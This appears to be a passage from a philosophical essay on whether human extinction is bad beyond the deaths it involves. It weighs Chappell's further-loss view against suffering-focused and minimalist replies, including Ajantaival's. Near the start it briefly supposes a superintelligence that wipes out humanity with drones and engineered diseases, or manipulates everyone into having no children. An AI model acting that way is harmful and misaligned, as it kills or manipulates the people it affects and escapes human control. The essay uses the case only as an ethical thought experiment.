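Human extinction involves a process, in which the last people die, and a lasting state, in which no people exist. On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process. Extinction through mass killing would be terrible, but there would be nothing bad about extinction if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result. Jan Narveson held a view like this. On a further-loss view, the state is also bad, because of everything that will never happen. Derek Parfit thought the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it was much greater than the difference between peace and losing 99%. Pro-extinctionists think the state is better than our continued existence, though nearly all of them, including Benatar, condemn killing people to bring it about.

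Suppose that an artificial superintelligence wipes us out with drones and engineered diseases. People on all sides would condemn the killing, but they would disagree about the absence of people afterward. A further-loss theorist would think it even worse than the killing, a pro-extinctionist would think it an improvement, and an equivalence theorist would think it adds nothing bad beyond the killing. Now suppose that the machine instead persuades everyone to have no children, using arguments that people freely accept. A further-loss theorist would still consider this a catastrophe. An equivalence theorist would have no complaint if the last generation lives well, and Benatar would be pleased. If the machine killed everyone instantly and painlessly, equivalence theorists would disagree about whether this was bad, depending on whether they think death can harm someone who feels nothing.

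Chappell's thesis makes him a further-loss theorist, but the thesis applies to this case only if the machine leaves a void. If the machine is sentient and flourishing, or creates billions of happy digital minds, the future isn't empty. Some philosophers would count such minds as part of humanity. Utopia is better than a barren rock, but that gives us no reason to prefer our own survival to replacement by equally happy machines.

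Chappell (2022), in *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, offers such a reason. He thinks the strongest objection to total utilitarianism is that it risks erasing the difference between killing someone and failing to create someone. He says it is clearly more important to save a young child with an anti-malarial bednet than to pay for fertility treatment that adds a child to the world. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of reason. We have an impersonal reason to want any good life to exist, and a further, person-directed reason to help people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. Both kinds of reason favor saving the child with the bednet, but only the impersonal kind favors creating the other child.

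Vasco Grilo tested this in the comments with a case in which a hundred people live for fifty years, then either live for fifty more or die and are replaced by a hundred new people who live equally well for fifty years. Total wellbeing is the same either way, and Grilo judged the outcomes morally identical. Chappell asked him to imagine being there in year 49, with the choice still open, and thought there was some moral reason to save the people already alive. If Chappell is right, we have the same reason to object to being replaced by happy machines.

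Each impersonal reason to create a life is weak, but Chappell argues that a vast number of them can add up to an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction. Another commenter, Ariel Simnegar, suggested measuring this by the proportion of the value of saving a life that is impersonal. Total utilitarians would put that proportion at 1. Chappell said he was most comfortable around 0.5 but could easily be swayed to anything between about 0.2 and 0.8. Crisp quotes an estimate of one quadrillion future people. If their lives would be about as good as the lives cut short, then at 0.2 the lives that never begin would matter 25,000 times as much as the deaths of eight billion people. The deaths would matter more only if the proportion were below 1 in 125,000.

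That calculation assumes that the quadrillionth life adds as much value as the first. Chappell is hopeful about variable value theories, which deny this. If there is a limit to the value that additional lives can add, the weak reasons don't add up indefinitely, and the loss of future people may not be far worse than the deaths of present ones. He would need to say how high the limit is before he could claim that the reason to prevent extinction is overwhelming.

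If the machine merely persuades us, his view also implies that no couple wrongs anybody by declining to have a child, yet the result of all their choices is a disaster. These claims are consistent because many permissible choices can add up to a bad outcome. Chappell thinks it would plausibly be wrong to neglect such a strong reason to prevent extinction, even though no particular person is wronged. But he also thinks that nobody should be coerced into parenthood, so he can urge people to have children but can only regret it if they still refuse.

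None of this will persuade an equivalence theorist who denies that we have even a weak reason to create a happy life. But people who are neutral about adding happy lives can have other reasons to want humanity to continue. They may care about unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe or a lasting peace. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler borrows a scenario from a P. D. James novel in which everyone has become infertile but lives out a normal lifespan. In a newspaper column about Scheffler's work, Nigel Warburton explains that much of what we do would then lose its point, and that we would still care that no generations would follow. An equivalence theorist can accept part of this, since a life without purpose is a harm to the person living it. Johann Frick goes further, arguing that humanity is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical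 capacities. On his view, we should want humanity to last, much as we want a great painting to last, without wanting as many people as possible.

Mogensen thinks these reasons support less than they seem to. Suppose a woman has a life worth +5, which would rise to +6 if a second person came to exist with a life worth +1. She would gain, and according to neutrality the new life is neither good nor bad, so it seems the world must be better. But two people at +5 each would be better than one at +6 and one at +1, since the total is higher and there is no inequality. According to neutrality, two people at +5 are no better than the woman alone at +5. So the world with lives at +6 and +1 can't be better than the woman alone either, and the new life cancels out her gain. In the same way, billions of new lives could cancel out the value of finishing our science or preserving our species. Someone who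 accepts neutrality can regret that extinction would leave these things undone, but may be unable to conclude that it would make the world worse overall.

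## Replies from suffering-focused ethics

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a nonprofit, answered "Don't Valorize the Void" in an unsigned, undated post. The Center argues that Chappell's charge applies only to minimalist views and misdescribes even those, and that total utilitarianism has worse implications.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give strong priority to reducing suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most of these views also allow that other things matter morally. Knutsson and Vinding point out that some suffering-focused ethicists care about virtues such as compassion, or weigh a principle about suffering against one about individual autonomy, rather than judging everything by its consequences.

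### Views that accept positive value

Many suffering-focused ethicists think that happiness is good in itself but doubt that it can make up for the worst suffering. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering, though it may outweigh milder kinds. Vinding's *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* defends a view of this sort, on which people's interest in avoiding extreme suffering comes before anything else. Crisp has similar doubts about an hour of torture, and the intuition is fairly common. In one small online survey, more than 40 percent of respondents said they would refuse a minute of extreme suffering for any number of happy years.

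Suppose utopia contains one billion people, each with 100 units of happiness and no suffering. In a second version, everyone also has one unit of mild suffering, such as the occasional stubbed toe. A third version adds one person whose whole life is torture. The table compares each world with the void, which scores 0.

| World | Minimalist view | Lexical view | Total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
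| Utopia without suffering | As good as the void (0) | Better | Better (+100 billion) |
| Utopia with mild suffering | Worse (−1 billion) | Better | Better (+99 billion) |
| The same, plus one life of torture | Worse | Worse | Better |

A lexical view meets both of Chappell's demands, since it recognises positive goods and ranks a true utopia above the void. But he and its defenders would still disagree about Omelas. If the child in the basement is in extreme misery, a lexical view implies that a barren rock would be better than the city, which Chappell calls a very good place. Any large population we could realistically expect will include somebody in agony, so in practice a lexical view ranks the void higher almost as often as a minimalist view does. Comparing utopia with a barren rock can't settle this disagreement, because nobody in utopia is in agony.

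Lexical views have a problem with where extreme suffering begins. If there is a sharp line, one person's suffering just past it matters more than the suffering of any number of people just short of it, although the two experiences are nearly the same. Some defenders replace the line with a range, and claim only that suffering clearly beyond the range outweighs any amount of suffering clearly short of it. This is easier to believe, but it gives no definite answer about the cases in between.

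Other suffering-focused views place the asymmetry in our duties rather than in the value of outcomes. Suppose you can spend an evening either helping a neighbour through a migraine or making a contented friend happier. You might think the neighbour has a claim on your help and the friend has little or none, even if the benefits are equally large. The Center's writers correctly say that someone can believe this and also believe that utopia would be better than the void, so Chappell's charge fails against such a view. His dilemma about reasons applies only to those who deny that we have any reason to bring about the better world.

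### Whether minimalists admire the void

The Center for Reducing Suffering denies that minimalists value the void for its own sake. They value the absence of suffering in it, and a world full of joyful life could lack suffering too. A minimalist would count a joyful world without suffering among the best possible worlds.

This is a fair description of motives. A traveller who books an empty hotel for the quiet would be just as pleased with a full one if the guests were silent. But Chappell's second demand is that utopia rank clearly above the void, and a tie does not meet it. Even the tie disappears if each life contains a single unit of suffering. Utopia then ranks a billion units below the void, even if each person also has a million units of joy.

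Teo Ajantaival, who has defended minimalist views at length, accepts this implication. In the book *Minimalist Axiologies*, Ajantaival (2024) considers a near-perfect paradise in which one person has one brief problem, just serious enough to count. If only experiences matter and we judge only by outcomes, a minimalist should prefer that this paradise not exist. Ajantaival thinks this sounds worse than it is because we imagine pressing a button that ends a world, and we are biased towards leaving things as they are. To remove the bias, Ajantaival suggests imagining an empty world and asking whether to create the paradise, knowing that this person will suffer.

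The change of example helps separate the ranking from our horror at killing. Yet many people would gladly create the paradise, and Chappell's comparison with a barren rock never involved a button. Ajantaival also notes that total utilitarians would end some worlds, such as one whose future joys and miseries exactly cancel out except for one extra pinprick. But such a world contains as much misery as joy, whereas the minimalist rejects a world with almost no misery.

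Chappell's charge holds in substance against minimalist views, at least those on which only experience matters, because they treat non-existence as a moral ideal. They allow other ideals too, but all of those would require every living thing to be free of trouble.

### Pleasure as relief

Whether this counts against minimalists depends on whether happiness has positive value. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival 2023) describes several theories on which it does not. One comes from the Epicureans, who distinguished the pleasure of removing a pain or lack, as when a thirsty man drinks, from the contentment of lacking nothing. They thought no pleasure could be higher than that contentment. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism similarly holds that an experience is bad for us to the extent that we crave to change it. On this view, a meditator at peace, a musician absorbed in playing and a person in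 dreamless sleep are all in an optimal state.

Some minimalist theories concern more than experience. The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that frustrated preferences are bad but that satisfied ones are no better than having no preference. On his view, if I give you a craving for cigarettes and then a cigarette, I have not made you better off. This kind of theory can count an early death as bad for the person who dies, since death ruins their plans. Other minimalist theories start from a list of goods such as autonomy and knowledge, and treat each as the absence of something bad, such as coercion or ignorance.

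Ajantaival offers two reasons to think that pleasure is never more than relief. First, many people who examine their pleasant experiences closely find nothing in them that is the opposite of suffering in the way that +5 is the opposite of −5. Second, our belief that pleasure is more than relief can be explained as mistaking a drop in discomfort or boredom for something good in itself. Ajantaival also thinks we are rarely, if ever, completely undisturbed while awake. If so, the woman who enjoyed her friend's cello playing without being bored, lonely or in pain probably had some faint restlessness that the music relieved.

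The view that pleasure is only relief from a lack is plausible for drinking when thirsty, but less so for pleasures you weren't seeking, such as the smell of lilac through the window when you are happily at work. A minimalist can say that the lilac relieved a lack you hadn't noticed, but then the theory relies on something introspection doesn't reveal, even though introspection was supposed to be the evidence for it. The Center for Reducing Suffering claims only that *much* of what we call positive experience may be relief. Chappell needs only a few kinds of exception, because a utopia could be full of those experiences.

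Tranquilism also implies that, for someone who already exists, fifty years of undisturbed joy would be no better than fifty years of dreamless sleep. People who are neutral about creating happy people can reject this, since they may still think that joy is good for those who exist. Minimalists have to accept it, so they must explain away the conviction that the joyful years would be better, which is much more widely shared than the one about barren rocks.

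Ajantaival answers that we judge lives by their effects on others as well as by what they contain. A doctor may have a painful life but prevent far more pain in her patients, and a minimalist can call that life well worth living. Critics object that Fehige's theory makes one year with every wish satisfied better than a century with one wish frustrated. Ajantaival replies that this holds only if the person affects nobody else. In the real world, someone who lives for a century can do much more good than someone who lives for a year. On this account, we are right to treasure friendship, health and curiosity, though they would have no value if they solved no problems for anyone.

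This lets minimalists keep much of ordinary morality, but it can't give value to the world as a whole. Suppose two friends would each suffer 10 units if they lived alone, but only 2 in each other's company. Given that the other exists, each friend makes the world better by 6 units, because she spares her friend 8 units of suffering and adds only 2 of her own. Yet together they suffer 4 units, so a minimalist must still say that it would be better if neither had existed. The same is true of a community of any size, however much its members help one another, as long as some suffering remains.

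### Why minimalists do not seek an empty world

Ajantaival argues that people who believe this still have strong reasons not to try to bring the void about. Their aim is to reduce suffering over all of time, taking account of risks, rather than to reach a perfect final state whatever the consequences. Extinction might not even reduce suffering. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again, or some other civilization could spread through space and cause more suffering than we would have. If humanity survives, it might also become able to relieve suffering beyond Earth.

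Minimalists also have more to gain by working with people who disagree with them. Suppose an empty future scores 0, a decent one −10 and a terrible one −10,000. Making the terrible future one percentage point less likely is then worth about 100 units, ten times as much as replacing the decent future with an empty one. Nearly everyone wants to avoid the terrible future, whereas any attempt to end humanity would make enemies, probably fail, and leave a more violent world. Ajantaival therefore recommends that minimalists treat nonviolence as an absolute rule in practice.

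These are good reasons, but most of them depend on facts that could have been different. With the numbers above, an extinction that reliably ruled out both populated futures would be better than either. Minimalists who don't judge acts by their outcomes alone avoid this problem, because they can hold that killing is wrong whatever it achieves. Chappell's criticism is about what minimalists regard as ideal, so it would be unfair to treat it as an accusation that they are dangerous, and their peaceful intentions don't answer it.

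### The reply to "Rethinking the Asymmetry"

Chappell's 2017 paper "Rethinking the Asymmetry" rests on his premise that it is good for awesome lives to come into existence. He lets readers judge the quality of a life "along whatever dimensions you take to be normatively relevant". A hedonist can imagine a life full of pleasure, and someone who values achievement can imagine a great career.

He also explains why people feel less reason to create awesome lives than to avoid creating miserable ones. Giving a child an awesome life takes an enormous investment, but we can avoid creating a miserable life by doing nothing. His example of the apple and the distant colony reverses this, because the happy colonists will exist unless you eat the apple. If you still have a reason not to eat it, the asymmetry can't be a matter of value, and the burden of raising children explains much of its appeal.

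In the apple example, the colonists still help one another. The test in the Center for Reducing Suffering's reply would remove that help by putting each awesome life in its own simulation. But isolation might also make the lives worse. If you think real friendship is part of a good life, a woman whose friends are all simulated doesn't have an awesome life by your standards, so your lukewarm reaction to her is weak evidence about the value of lives that are awesome. The test works best on people who think that only the quality of experience matters.

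Another objection in the reply depends on whether the colonists' lives contain heartbreak, failure and death, as even the best actual lives do. If they don't, the example has little bearing on decisions about having children. If they do, we may have good reason to eat the apple, since this would prevent all those bads and the colonists' absence would cause no problem. Chappell can accept the first point, because a claim about utopia doesn't need to settle whether a particular couple should have a child. The second point assumes that something that causes no problem can't be a loss, which he denies.

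A further objection is that resources used to create an awesome life could instead prevent an extremely bad one. The reply's author points out that Chappell gives no argument for choosing the former. This seems right. Someone can agree that awesome lives are good and still hold that we should never create them if that means leaving people in agony. Chappell himself thinks that saving a child matters more than creating one, although he allows that creating enough new lives could matter more.

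### The very repugnant conclusion

The Center's remaining argument is that even if minimalist views have an unattractive implication about the void, total utilitarianism has a more unattractive one about torture. Total utilitarianism implies the very repugnant conclusion, which is that for any world of wonderful lives, there is a better world that contains a great many hellish lives and an enormous number of lives barely worth living. If utopia is one billion people at +100, a world with one billion people in torment at −100 and 201 billion people at +1 is better by a billion units. Compared with the void, 101 billion people at +1 would be enough to justify the torment. Ajantaival adds that each life at +1 could contain unbearable agony and just slightly more bliss, rather than being bland.

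In a related case, "creating hell to please the blissful", the people who benefit are already extremely happy. A trillion people have a welfare of +99, and adding a billion people at −100 would raise each of the original trillion to +100. The gain is a trillion units and the loss is 100 billion, so total utilitarianism favours creating the hell. The Center for Reducing Suffering finds accepting such trades less plausible than consistently preferring worlds with less suffering.

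Both cases count heavily against total utilitarianism, but minimalist views that only add up suffering have a similar implication. If each of a trillion people has a mild ache, then on such a view it would be better to create a billion lives of torment if that made every ache one unit milder. Ajantaival considers this less repugnant because it at least relieves someone's suffering, and notes that minimalists can avoid this implication by giving extreme suffering lexical priority. The comparison suggests that much of the problem comes from letting tiny benefits to vast numbers of people outweigh torment, whether those benefits are pleasure or relief from suffering.

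Chappell doesn't appear to have answered either of the Center's pieces, but he isn't committed to these trades. He is looking for an alternative to total utilitarianism, and his argument needs only the claim that good lives have some positive value. Someone can accept that claim and still hold that extra happiness can do only so much good, or that no amount of it justifies torture. The Center's own post describes suffering-focused ethicists who hold the second view. They prefer utopia to the void but refuse to create hell for the blissful, so a reader appalled by the torture chambers doesn't need to become a minimalist.
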